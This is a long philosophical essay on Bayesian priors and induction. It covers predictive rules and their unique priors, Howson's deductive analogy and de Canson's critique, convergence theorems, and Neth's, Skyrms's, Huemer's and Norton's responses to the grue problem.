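A commenter on the first post said that people are slow to update their priors. Yudkowsky replied that priors over sequences don't update, and that "they are what does the updating". With the random p, three red balls raise the probability that the next is red from 1/2 to 4/5. The learner gets 4/5 by dividing 1/5 by 1/4, and both of these totals in the original table stay the same. Many statisticians speak of updating a prior because they treat each posterior as the prior for the next observation, but both descriptions give the same predictions.

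His phrase still overstates the prior's role, because a table of probabilities does nothing until somebody updates it on evidence. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comments on his second post, where he wrote that a learner with a good prior and no means of updating it "would stay frozen in time". The prior fixes what is learned only in combination with an updating rule, which may or may not be neutral.

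The same table can also include uncertainty about the urn itself. If we think the three stories equally likely, we average their probabilities and get about 0.116 for three reds and 0.076 for four, so after three reds the next is red with probability 0.65. The story with a random p contributes most to this figure because it made three reds much more probable than the other two did. The learner has in effect learned something about how to learn, without changing the table she started with.

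### From predictions back to a prior

So far the prior came first and the predictions followed. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* also goes the other way. Imagine a computer program that takes the record of past draws and returns the probability that the next ball is red. For the random p, this probability is (R + 1)/(R + W + 2), where R and W are the numbers of red and white balls drawn so far. To find the probability of the sequence RWWRR, we ask the program about one ball at a time and multiply:

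1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60

Repeating this for every sequence of ten balls fills in the table of 1,024 entries.

The method works for any program of this kind. Let r be a rule that, after every history of outcomes, gives each possible next outcome a probability, with these probabilities adding to 1. Define the probability of a whole sequence as

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = r(x₁) × r(x₂ | x₁) × … × r(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

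If we add this up over all values of xₙ, the last factor sums to 1 and leaves the formula for n − 1 outcomes. Repeating the step removes every factor and leaves a total of 1, so P is a probability distribution, and its values for short sequences agree with its values for longer ones. If we divide P(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) by P(x₁, …, xₙ), everything cancels except r(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A learner who starts with P and conditionalises therefore makes the same predictions as r.

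No prior other than P leads to the same predictions as r. By the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, every distribution over sequences is the product of its step-by-step conditional probabilities. If a distribution Q led to the same predictions as r, its factors would be those in the formula for P, so Q would be P. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, call this obvious for a fixed number of observations. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends the result to infinite sequences.

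A complete rule for two emeralds needs three numbers: the probability a that the first is green, the probability b that the second is green if the first is green, and the probability c that the second is green if the first is blue. The prior is ab for GG, a(1 − b) for GB, (1 − a)c for BG and (1 − a)(1 − c) for BB. Setting a = 1/2, b = 1/3 and c = 2/3 gives Neth's grue prior.

A prior fixes a rule's predictions except after draws to which the rule gave zero probability. Suppose a rule gives white zero probability on the first draw, and the ball is white. The rule may still give a probability for the second draw, but the prior does not determine it, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Two rules that differ only in their predictions after such draws therefore have the same prior.

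Some statisticians prefer to start from the predictions. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe the approach as a form of "Bayesian learning without the prior", and a 2021 paper is titled *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior*. The prior they do without is one over parameters, such as the number p for the urn. They still use a distribution over sequences, so their approach doesn't contradict the chain-rule result. One commenter told Yudkowsky that statisticians would normally call his kind of prior a "model".

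### An exact description that explains little

The prior-based view is exact for any predictor that gives a probability after every history. Two such predictors disagree after some history to which they give positive probability if and only if they have different priors. This includes learners that change their methods. A program that follows one formula for a hundred draws and then switches to another has a single prior that includes the switch, and Yudkowsky says the same of an AI that rewrites its own code.

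The result does not fully extend to learners that don't output probabilities. If a program outputs only "red", its answer is consistent with every prior that makes red more likely than white. Candidate-Elimination sometimes gives no answer, so its behaviour does not determine a single prior either.

However, any prediction rule has a prior that matches it exactly, because the proof assumes only that r's outputs are probabilities. This includes a rule that always reverses the formula for the random p, and so gives red 1/5 after three reds, and a rule that somebody made up by rolling dice for each history. If we work out a learner's prior from its predictions, we therefore cannot use the prior to explain those predictions. For example, if a program gives 4/5 for red after three reds, we cannot explain this by saying that its prior makes RRRR four times as probable as RRRW, because we calculated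 that ratio from the 4/5.

The urns seemed more informative because we knew how somebody had filled them. We knew this independently of the predictions, and a different account of the filling would have changed what we predicted. A prior explains a prediction when we have grounds for the prior that don't depend on the prediction.

Without a complete rule for forecasting, we may not know which prior a learner has. Berti and colleagues count it as an advantage of starting from predictions that a forecaster can choose each one after seeing the earlier outcomes, and that any choice is allowed. A forecaster who does this for ten balls makes ten forecasts, but a complete rule for ten balls contains 1,023, one for each history that could precede a draw. Many priors agree with her ten forecasts but differ on the others, so she has a definite prior only if there is a fact about what she would have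 forecast in the cases that never arose.

A learner is also unlikely to store such a table. Schwarz notes that 1,000 ravens, each black or white, can appear in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, and that a creature with limited memory could not store a probability for each. It needs something more compact that produces the same predictions. Yudkowsky's program for the random p keeps two counts and a formula. It has no table of 1,024 entries to edit, so to make it expect fewer reds we would have to change the formula or what it counts.

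## Whether Bayesian updating is itself neutral

A learner needs both a prior and an updating rule to make a prediction, so an odd prediction can come from either. Ada and Ben are each about to observe two emeralds. Ada holds the colour prior from the two-emerald example, on which the stones probably match. Ben holds the grue prior, on which they probably differ. The first stone is green. Ben conditionalises, which gives a probability of 1/3 that the second is green. Ada also sees that the first stone is green, but she uses the probability she had assigned to the second being green if the first was blue. That is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, the same as Ben's.

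If the first stone had been blue, they would also have agreed, with both giving green 2/3. Here are the probabilities of a second green after a first green for each prior and each rule:

| | Conditionalising | Swapping green and blue, like Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Colour prior | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Grue prior | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Uniform prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ben expects blue because of his prior. Ada expects it because of her rule, since conditionalising on the same prior would have given her a probability of 2/3 that the second stone would match the first. Once they have seen the first stone, they give the same answer to any question about the second. Before that, they disagreed about the pair, because Ada thought a match 2/3 probable and Ben thought it only 1/3 probable. Ada would have wanted an even-money bet on a match, and Ben would not.

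If we multiply each person's predictions to recover a prior, we get the grue prior for both Ada and Ben. This is right for Ben but contradicts what Ada thought about the pair. If someone insists that the grue prior was Ada's real prior all along, and that everyone conditionalises on their real prior, they make it true by definition that the commitment is in the prior and not in the updating.

Conditionalisation preserves the odds between possibilities that fit the evidence, so it does not itself favour green or grue. It is less clear whether anyone can recommend the rule while staying neutral about the prior.

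### The analogy with deduction

Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, accepts Hume's argument that observations alone cannot justify a prediction, but claims that there are still sound inductive inferences, which he models on deduction. A logician can call the argument "All emeralds are grue, and this is an emerald, so this is grue" valid without believing that all emeralds are grue, because validity concerns only the step from premises to conclusion. Howson likewise treats the prior as a premise and the posterior as a conclusion. As he puts it, "you must put synthetic judgements in to get synthetic judgements out", where a synthetic judgement is one that logic alone cannot settle.

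Howson supports the analogy with a theorem about betting. A person states the odds she considers fair on some propositions. Her odds are consistent, in his sense, if they can be extended to every proposition in her language while any combination of fair bets still counts as fair. Howson proves that her odds are consistent exactly when they obey the axioms of probability. He compares this result to the theorems that show a system of deductive logic is sound and complete. The axioms allow both the colour prior and the grue prior, and he thinks any principle for choosing between priors would go beyond logic. On this view, Ben has reasoned as well as anyone who starts from the colour prior and expects a second green stone.

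Critics think this is not enough to justify induction. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (de Canson, 2025) traces their objection to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, from whom Howson took much of his view. Ramsey wrote in 1926 that the opinions a person reaches by conditionalising are justified only if her initial opinions were, and he thought it meaningless to ask whether they were. Samir Okasha argued similarly in 2005 that conditionalising fixes the posterior only once we have a prior, and that Bayesian theory requires only that the prior be coherent. Marc Lange added in 2011 that even a proof that we must conditionalise would not explain why we must reason inductively, unless it came with limits on acceptable priors.

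The critics are right that Ben's conclusion is no better justified than his prior, but Howson says this himself. He set out to justify inductive reasoning separately from its results, so he and his critics are answering different questions. De Canson strengthens Howson's case with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that nobody can begin an inquiry by doubting everything. People start with a mass of opinions, so what needs justifying is how they change them.

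Max Albert raised a different objection, that the Bayesian theory explains nothing because every pattern of predictions fits some prior. Howson replied that physical theories also fit a vast range of behaviour until someone specifies the initial conditions. This is a fair defence of the theory as a logic, but not of explanations that infer the prior from the predictions they are meant to explain.

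According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's notice *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, many people now find Howson's solution to Hume's problem persuasive. De Canson argues that it fails on its own terms.

### Wide scope and narrow scope

Her argument depends on a distinction that Christopher Meacham drew in 2016 between two ways of reading the rule:

- On the narrow-scope reading, if a learner has prior p, then she ought to adopt the matching posterior when she learns E.
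- On the wide-scope reading, a learner ought to make it the case that, if she has prior p, she adopts the matching posterior when she learns E.

The narrow and wide rules differ in how much the word "ought" covers. Ben has the grue prior and has seen a green stone. The narrow rule implies that he ought to assign probability 1/3 to a second green stone. The wide rule implies only that he ought not to combine the grue prior with any other answer, so he could also have complied by never having had that prior.

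de Canson argues that Howson needs the narrow reading, because a rule of inference has to tell people what to conclude from the premises they have. But some of the best-known arguments for conditionalisation support only the wide reading.

One of these is an argument about betting that Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. Suppose Ada has announced her unusual rule, and a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays £3 if the second stone is green. If the first stone is blue, the bookmaker cancels the sale and refunds her. Her probability for a second green given a first green is 2/3, so she considers £2 a fair price and buys the ticket. She also accepts an even bet of 50p that the first stone is green. If it is blue, she loses 50p. If it is green, she wins 50p, but her new probability for a second green is 1/3, so she values the ticket at only £1 and sells it back at that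 price. She therefore loses 50p overall whichever colour the first stone is.

The argument shows that Ada's prior and her announced plan conflict, but not which of them she should give up. It also depends on her announcing the plan because, as Howson points out, a bookmaker cannot exploit a person in this way if she changes her mind only when the evidence arrives.

An obvious reply to de Canson is that once Ben sees the green stone, he can no longer have started from a different prior, so even the wide rule now requires him to say 1/3. We reason this way about drinking and driving. A person ought not to do both, so once he has drunk, he ought not to drive. But the reason against driving still applies after the drink, whereas the betting argument gives a reason against a plan. If Ben had no plan, it gives him no reason to say 1/3 now.

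Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument in 2006 that does support the narrow reading. They ask which updating rule will make a learner's opinions most accurate, as judged by her own prior. Let the penalty for a forecast be the square of its distance from the truth, with the truth counted as 1 if the second stone is green and 0 if it is blue. The colour prior makes a second green 2/3 probable after a first green. By its standard, the forecast 2/3 has an expected penalty of

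2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)² = 2/9,

and the forecast 1/3 has an expected penalty of

2/3 × (2/3)² + 1/3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

Ada should therefore have said 2/3. If we judge by the grue prior instead, the two penalties are swapped, so Ben was right to say 1/3. By this argument, each learner should follow their own prior.

De Canson argues that a justification of conditionalisation must also justify keeping as much of the prior as possible, because the rule discards only what the evidence excludes. There is no reason to stay close to a prior that is mere prejudice. Anyone who says that a learner ought to stay close to their prior has therefore already endorsed that prior, and cannot justify the narrow rule of conditionalisation while leaving the prior unjustified.

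She concludes that Bayesians must either keep conditionalisation and justify priors, for which orthodox Bayesianism has no resources, or look for another logic of induction. Ramsey did the latter, judging habits of reasoning by how often they lead to true beliefs. De Canson (2020) had already denied, in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, that conditionalisation brings us closer to answering Hume. Given conditionalisation, a justification of someone's opinions at any one time would justify them at every other time, so it is as hard to find later in her inquiry as at the beginning.

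### Sound steps and instructions

The best answer for Howson's side is his own denial that conditionalisation is a generally valid rule. He thought that learning E sometimes changes a person's probabilities given E, and that consistency may even demand such a change. De Canson presents her version of his view as a reconstruction that goes beyond what he claimed, but on this point it also conflicts with what he wrote.

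In his example, a person is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 but thinks a drug may make her doubt it tomorrow. Because she is certain of the sum, she must also give it probability 1 conditional on being only 90% sure of it tomorrow. The next day she notices that she is 90% sure. If she conditionalised on this, she would become 100% sure, which contradicts what she has just noticed. Such examples show that the rule is not a law of logic, but they usually involve evidence about the learner's own opinions, so they don't threaten ordinary learning about emeralds.

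He replaced it with a conditional result. Let P be the learner's old probabilities and Q her new ones. If Q(E) = 1 and Q(H | E) = P(H | E), then Q(H) = P(H | E). This follows because, when she is certain of E, her probability of H equals her probability of H given E. The second condition means that learning E has not changed her probability of H given E.

Howson compares this with modus ponens, the deductive rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Suppose I believe today that if the shop is open, the lights are on, and tomorrow I find the shop open. I must conclude that the lights are on only if I still believe the conditional, and seeing a dark window may well make me give it up. Modus ponens rules out accepting both premises while rejecting the conclusion, but it doesn't require me to keep the premises.

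Read this way, the rule does not depend on whether the prior is justified. If a learner is certain that the first stone is green, and still gives a probability of 2/3 to the second being green given that the first is, she cannot consistently give the second being green a probability of 1/3. This holds whether her 2/3 comes from careful study or from a whim. So de Canson's argument counts against the many Bayesians who treat conditionalisation as an instruction, but it does not refute Howson's weaker claim.

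The weaker claim leaves Howson's logic with no grounds for calling Ada mistaken. After seeing the green stone, she gives a second green a probability of 1/3, and her probability for it given a first green is now also 1/3, so her new opinions are consistent with one another. They differ from her old ones, but Howson considers that no more inconsistent than believing something yesterday and denying it today. To get from the colour prior to an expectation of green, a learner must also keep her conditional probabilities when the evidence comes in, and consistency does not require her to. If she does keep them, the prior settles how she generalises, but keeping them is a further part of her inductive commitment.

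The same condition applies to Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Someone with the colour prior who glimpses the first stone in poor light may be only 80% sure that it is green. Her probability that the second stone is green is 2/3 if the first is green and 1/3 if it is not. Jeffrey's rule weights these by her confidence in each case, which gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Howson accepts this calculation only if the glimpse has not changed the 2/3 and the 1/3.

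Other rules depart further from the learner's earlier opinions. In *Objective bayesianism, bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson defends a rule that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, relies on the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most evenly spread probabilities that the evidence allows. If a learner knows only that the first emerald is green, this rule gives the second a probability of 1/2 of being green, whether she began with Ada's prior or Ben's. Williamson grants that his rule can disagree with conditionalisation and counts this against conditionalisation. He also rejects the betting argument. A learner who followed his rule here would fail to generalise from one emerald to the next because of the rule itself, since changing her earlier opinions would make no difference.

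### How fast evidence overrides a prior

Bayesians often say that the prior matters little because enough evidence will override it. For grue, whether this is true depends on the probabilities the prior assigns to hypotheses that the evidence has not yet contradicted.

Give "all emeralds are green" a prior of 1/2. Divide the other half among hypotheses of the form "green up to and including observation t, and blue from observation t + 1 on", one for each t from 1 upwards. After n green emeralds, every hypothesis with t less than n is false, and the odds between "all green" and each of the others are what they were at the start. If W is the total prior weight of the surviving switch hypotheses, the posterior of "all green" is

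(1/2) / (1/2 + W).

Evidence therefore helps "all green" only by eliminating rivals, and how fast it does so depends on where the prior has put their weight:

| Prior weight of a switch after observation t | All green, after 10 greens | All green, after 1,000 greens | Next is green, after 1,000 greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−(t+1) | 512/513, about 0.998 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1/(2t(t+1)) | 10/11, about 0.909 | 1000/1001, about 0.999 | about 0.999999 |
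| 1/2 for t = 1,000, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the top row, the surviving weight after n greens is 2⁻ⁿ. In the middle row it is 1/(2n), which shrinks much more slowly. In the bottom row it stays at 1/2 until observation 1,001. If that emerald is green, the probability of "all green" jumps from 1/2 to 1. A learner with this prior predicts each of the first thousand emeralds with complete confidence and is right every time, but then gives the next one only a probability of 1/2 of being green.

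Howson describes two general results on this question, known as convergence theorems. The first, from Paul Halmos's 1950 book on measure theory, concerns a learner who conditionalises on an endless sequence of observations. Her probability for a hypothesis about the sequence tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except possibly on a set of sequences to which her prior gives probability 0. The second, published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, concerns two learners whose priors give probability 0 to exactly the same events. As they see more of the same data, their probabilities for the future become arbitrarily close, except possibly on a set of sequences to which both priors give probability 0.

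The priors in the top and middle rows of the table meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. The prior in the bottom row assigns probability 0 to some events that the other two consider possible, such as a switch after observation 50. If the 51st emerald is blue, a learner with either of the other priors concludes that a switch has occurred, but a learner with the bottom prior cannot conditionalise because she would have to divide by zero.

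A prior can give the truth probability 0 without looking dogmatic. The colour prior, extended to an endless supply of emeralds, gives n greens in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). This probability falls towards 0 as n grows, so an endless run of greens has probability 0. Someone with this prior grows more confident with each green emerald that the next will be green. But she still gives "all emeralds are green" probability 0 however many green ones she sees, even if it is true.

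The learner's own prior determines which sequences count as negligible exceptions. Howson notes that the convergence theorems therefore describe how confident a consistent learner must be at the outset that she will reach the truth, but do not guarantee that she will.

They also don't limit how many observations the learner may need. For any number N, a learner can give "all green" a probability of 1/2, give a switch to blue after observation N a probability of 0.499, and spread the remaining 0.001 over all the other switching dates so that none is excluded. If every emerald is green, her probability for "all green" will tend to 1. Yet after N green emeralds it is still only about 0.5, and she gives the next emerald about an even chance of being blue. Since N can be as large as we like, no fixed number of green emeralds is enough for every prior of this kind.

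## Random sampling as a reason to give grue a low prior

If the prior settles whether a learner expects green or grue emeralds, anyone who thinks the learner should expect green has to explain what is wrong with a prior that favours grue. Many Bayesians have said only that grue hypotheses must have low priors, and Branden Fitelson remarked in 2008 that this can look like a prejudice written into the formalism. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth tries to supply a reason by arguing that, in the conditions most favourable to induction, a learner cannot give much probability to the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. His argument depends on a property of priors called exchangeability.

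### Priors that ignore order

A prior is exchangeable if it gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability. With three emeralds, GGB, GBG and BGG must be equally probable, but GGG may have a different probability. The colour prior and the priors for all three urns of red and white balls are exchangeable. A learner with such a prior can forget the order of her observations, because only the numbers of green and blue emeralds affect what she expects next.

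The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem about these priors in 1937. If a prior is exchangeable over an endless sequence of emeralds, it matches the opinions of somebody who thinks each emerald has the same unknown chance of being green, independently of the others, and who spreads her probability over the possible values of that chance. The learner doesn't have to believe in chances but, as Schwarz explains, she reasons as if she did. She must also be confident that, with enough observations, her probability for green will come close to the actual frequency of green.

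In an endless sequence, then, a green emerald never makes the next one less likely to be green, since it shifts probability towards higher chances of green. In a finite sequence it can, as with the urn of five red balls and five white ones. Persi Diaconis showed in 1977 that a finite exchangeable prior matches random draws without replacement from an urn whose contents may be uncertain.

Exchangeable learners can learn how often each colour occurs, but not a pattern in the order. Suppose someone with the colour prior, extended to an endless supply, sees emeralds in the order GBGBGB. Before each of the six draws, her probability for green is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and 4/7. She gives green a probability of 1/2 whenever the next emerald is green, and more than 1/2 whenever it is blue. After six draws her probability is back at 1/2, as it would be after six thousand alternating draws. Other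 exchangeable priors have the same limitation, because they must give GBGBGB the same probability as GGGBBB and the 18 other orderings of three greens and three blues, and must lead to the same prediction after any of them.

To learn the alternation, she needs a prior with a weaker symmetry. For example, she could keep separate counts of what follows a green emerald and what follows a blue one. In GBGBGB, both emeralds that followed a blue one were green. Applying the colour prior's formula to those two cases alone gives the next emerald a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 of being green. Extensions of de Finetti's theorem cover such priors, which statisticians call partially exchangeable. Suppes warns that animals in the wild find few of the neat symmetries that statisticians like, so a learner's surroundings may not suit an exchangeable prior.

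### From random sampling to exchangeability

Neth derives exchangeability from two conditions. The first is random sampling, which means the learner gives the same probability to every order in which she might observe the emeralds. The second is that green is observation-independent, which means learning which emeralds are green would not change the probabilities she gives to those orders. If an angel told her that she was about to observe one green emerald and one blue one, she would have no reason to expect the green one first.

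Exchangeability follows from counting the orders in which the emeralds can come up. Suppose that k of n emeralds are green. There are n! possible orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Each colour sequence with k greens comes from k!(n − k)! of these orders, because swapping green emeralds with one another, or blue ones with one another, leaves the sequence unchanged. All the orders are equally probable, and by the second condition they stay equally probable once we fix which emeralds are green. So every colour sequence with k greens has the same probability.

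Now let the grue hypothesis be that the first k emeralds are green and the rest are blue. That is only one of the possible orderings of k greens and n − k blues, and the number of these orderings is

(n choose k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!).

The orderings are equally probable and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the grue hypothesis has a prior of at most 1/(n choose k). If the first five emeralds are green and the rest blue, the limit is 1/252 for ten emeralds, 1/15,504 for twenty and 1/2,118,760 for fifty. A learner reaches the limit only if she is certain that exactly k of the n emeralds are green. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because an all-green sequence has only one ordering.

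Neth also works through a case with four emeralds, where the grue hypothesis is GGBB. Suppose the learner gives probability 1/5 to each possible number of greens, from none to four. "All green" gets the full 1/5. GGBB has to share its 1/5 with the five other orderings of two greens and two blues, so it gets 1/30. The first two emeralds then turn out to be green, which leaves four sequences with a total prior of 1/3. Conditionalising divides each by that total:

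| Sequence | Prior | After two greens |
|---|---|---|
| GGGG | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| GGGB | 1/20 | 3/20 |
| GGBG | 1/20 | 3/20 |
| GGBB | 1/30 | 1/10 |

The odds of "all green" to "all grue" are still 6 to 1 after the evidence, because both hypotheses fit it. The probability that the third emerald is green is now 3/4.

Despite the limit, a learner can give the grue hypothesis a tiny prior and still end up certain of it. If she knows that a bag holds five green stones and five blue ones, the prior of drawing five greens followed by five blues is 1/252. After drawing five greens, she should give this hypothesis probability 1. In general, exchangeability makes "all green" more probable than "all grue" only if the probability of n greens is greater than the probability of exactly k greens divided by (n choose k). With ten emeralds and k = 5, she must therefore think exactly five greens less than 252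 times as probable as ten to favour "all green".

The argument also does not count against the grue prior for two emeralds, which gave GB and BG 1/3 each and is therefore exchangeable. It does count against the version for 100 emeralds in which t falls after the 99th, because that prior gives probability 1/101 to 99 greens followed by a blue, but only about 1 in 500,000 to a blue followed by 99 greens. Neth's conditions therefore exclude an expectation that colour will depend on order, but allow a learner to expect blue because she thinks she has used up the green stones.

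### The mirror-image argument

A critic could make the same argument with grue in place of green. If a prior is exchangeable for grue, it gives the same probability to every ordering of the same numbers of grue and bleen emeralds. "All green" then means k grue emeralds followed by n − k bleen ones, which is one of (n choose k) equally probable orderings, so its prior is at most 1/(n choose k). Exchangeability puts no such limit on "all grue", because a sequence of n grue emeralds has only one ordering.

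Neth replies that exchangeability for grue does not follow from random sampling. With two emeralds, it requires "grue, then bleen" to be as probable as "bleen, then grue". In ordinary colours, the first sequence is two green emeralds (GG) and the second is two blue ones (BB). But a learner who samples at random may well think blue emeralds more common than green ones. Suppose she gives BB a probability of 0.6 and GG 0.4. She has no opinion about the order of the stones, and her prior is exchangeable for green, since GB and BG both have probability 0. It is not exchangeable for grue, because GG and BB have different probabilities.

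Learning that a stone is grue gives this learner information about its place in the order. A stone a is grue if it is green and comes first (probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) or if it is blue and comes second (probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If she learns only that a is grue, her probability that it comes second rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. Learning only that it is green would leave that probability at 0.5.

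The reply does not depend on a preference for blue. Neth gives a case with four stones, two known to be green and two known to be blue. A stone has the grue-like property if it comes first and is green, or comes later and is blue. If the first stone is green, three stones have the property, and if the first is blue, only one does. So someone who learns that exactly one stone has the property can conclude that this stone does not come first.

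These examples show that random sampling makes neither grue nor green independent of order. That independence is Neth's second condition, and a critic can reverse it by holding that whether a stone is grue has nothing to do with when we draw it. A stone's colour would then depend on its place in the sequence. Neth compares this view to believing in magic and points out that nobody acquires it merely by growing up with the word "grue". A person who speaks of grue and bleen can still think that green is the property that does not vary with the order. The commitment therefore lies in an assumption about independence, which translating between the two vocabularies doesn't change.

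Neth does not claim to justify that assumption to a determined sceptic. He treats both conditions as constraints on the learner's prior rather than as facts about emeralds, and he allows that our independence assumptions may have no objective grounds. Real mining does not obviously meet the first condition. In one of his examples, green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and lie closer to the surface, so miners find them first. He thinks a failed prediction in that case would not be paradoxical, and that grue is puzzling because it seems to threaten induction even when sampling is ideal. John Moreland argued along related lines in *On Projecting Grue* (1976), where he denied that we can rule out grue a priori and treated questions about which predicates to project as questions about the ways a sample is random.

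### Skyrms and the choice of symmetry

The philosopher Brian Skyrms draws a more permissive conclusion from de Finetti's theorem. As Schwarz reports his position, a learner whose prior is exchangeable for a pair of predicates will expect their past frequencies to continue, whether the pair is green and blue or grue and bleen. Each learner reasons inductively by her own standards and expects the other to make terrible predictions. The inductive commitment is then the choice of which property to treat as independent of order, and coherence does not favour either choice.

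Schwarz calls this capitulation to the sceptic, because it gives no reason to call someone irrational for expecting a white raven after 100 black ones. Skyrms (2014), in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, holds that scepticism comes in grades and that there is not much to say about complete scepticism. The theorem is a reply to someone who doubts that observed frequencies are any guide to later ones, but only if they grant that order is irrelevant to colour.

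As an account of what makes a learner generalise, Skyrms's view fits the examples better than Schwarz's complaint suggests. Neth has shown that a prior exchangeable for grue conflicts with beliefs most people hold about drawing stones from a bag. Those people have a good reason to reject such a prior, but the reason depends on beliefs that are already part of their own priors.

### Starting from what explains the outcomes

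Michael Huemer looks for an objective constraint instead. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, he starts from the Principle of Indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives we have no reason to choose between. But we can list the alternatives in different ways and get different probabilities. Suppose Sue took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If every duration is equally probable, the chance that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If every average speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally probable, the chance is 2/3, because she would have had to average more than about 67 miles an hour.

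Induction has the same problem, since indifference between sequences gives the uniform prior and indifference between frequencies gives the colour prior.

Huemer proposes that we apply the principle to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. Sue's speed explains how long her journey took, so we should be indifferent between speeds, and the answer is 2/3. In another example, somebody draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The draw explains the state of the lamp, so we should give a probability of 1/3 to the lamp being on. Similarly, if a process has a fixed chance of producing outcome A, that chance helps to explain the outcomes, so we should spread our probability evenly over the possible chances, as with the urn whose p somebody picked at random. After 98 As in a row, the probability of another is then 99%.

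The proposal depends on a disputed view of laws of nature. On the rival Humean view, laws and chances only summarise what happens, so particular events come before them in the order of explanation. Huemer accepts that the Humean view leads back to the uniform prior, and counts this as a reason to reject it. A Humean with other reasons for the view could reply that Huemer chose his metaphysics to get the predictions he wanted.

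As with the colour prior, a law that A always happens would keep a probability of 0 whatever the evidence. Huemer considers reserving a probability of 1/4 for such a law, another 1/4 for a law that A never happens, and spreading the remaining 1/2 over chances. After 97 As in a row, the first law would have a probability of 98%. But after a single A, the probability that the next result is also A would already be 5/6, which he finds hard to believe. He suggests further adjustments that would slow the learning down, but each adds another choice to the prior.

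Huemer sets grue-like predicates aside at the outset, and his principle alone would not exclude them. A critic could suppose that emeralds have a fixed chance p of being grue, so their chance of being green changes at t from p to 1 − p. This would explain the outcomes just as well as a fixed chance of being green. If we spread probability evenly over the values of p, then after 98 grue emeralds the next has a 99% probability of being grue, and so of being blue if t has just passed. Explanatory priority gives us a reason to start from chances, but we still have to decide which chance stays the same over time.

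### Norton's material theory

Neth and Huemer both look for the right prior, but John Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general rule. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2022), he defends the view that all induction is local, justified by facts about a domain rather than by a formal schema. Any induction rules out something that its premises allow, so we can always imagine circumstances in which it would fail. Whether it works in our circumstances is a matter of fact. Norton adds that no single fact justifies every induction, and that statements such as "nature is uniform" are either false or too vague to help.

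Norton's main example is Marie Curie, who after years of work had a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. From this one sample, she concluded that radium chloride forms needle-shaped crystals that look exactly like those of barium chloride. She did not conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris or comes in tenths of a gram, although these were equally true of her sample. According to Norton, her inference was justified by Haüy's Principle, a result of nineteenth-century chemistry that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. The principle covers crystal form but not location or weight. Her inference was still risky, because some substances have more than one form.

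He also gives a mathematical example. The numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 could continue with 9 if they are the odd numbers, or with 11 if they are 1 and the odd primes. If they are the page numbers on the right-hand side of a book, we should expect 9. The odd numbers are also the relative distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, a result Galileo published in 1638. Galileo knew that these ratios are the same whatever unit of time we use. If we double the unit, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The sequence with the primes fails this test because it continues 11, 13, so the doubled intervals give 4, 12 and 24, which are in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6.

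Norton reports that the only laws that hold for every unit of time are those in which the total distance grows as a fixed power p of the time. The first two distances, 1 and 3, make the total after two units four times the total after one, so 2ᵖ = 4 and p = 2. Because the law of falling bodies holds for every unit of time, these two measurements leave only one continuation.

Norton also counts random sampling among the facts that can justify using probabilities in a particular domain, whereas Neth treats it as a feature of the learner's opinions. The difference matters when the learner's opinions don't match the facts. If somebody has shaken a bag thoroughly but the learner suspects a trick, the sampling is random but her prior need not be exchangeable, so the shaking does not explain what she predicts. By contrast, Haüy's Principle could guide Curie because chemists had already learned it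 from other crystals.

### No universal calculus

Norton also argues in general that no calculus can supply its own starting point. He gives an informal version of the argument in *The Material Theory of Induction* and a technical one in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*. He calls a calculus complete if it determines how strongly any proposition supports any other from their logical relations alone, without a prior or other outside judgement.

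Suppose the police are looking for an art thief who is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. They learn that he is in an Atlantic port, which rules out Pittsburgh. The three remaining cities are logically alike, because swapping names such as "Boston" and "New York" leaves every entailment intact. A complete calculus must therefore give the three cities equal support, which in a probabilistic calculus is 1/3 each.

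The police may try to improve on this by listing possible hideouts. With ten in each city, Boston still gets 1/3. But suppose the thief has a confederate at headquarters, who divides the Boston hideouts more finely until there are 1,000. The calculus treats all the hideouts alike, so Boston's share rises to 1,000/1,020, or 98%. If the confederate divides the New York hideouts instead, Boston's share falls to about 1%. The police have learned nothing new about the thief, and a further division can change the result again, however long their list becomes. Norton shows that a complete calculus can give stable answers only if it is trivial and assigns the same support everywhere. The police could refuse to divide the list any further, but they would need a reason for stopping there that logic does not provide.

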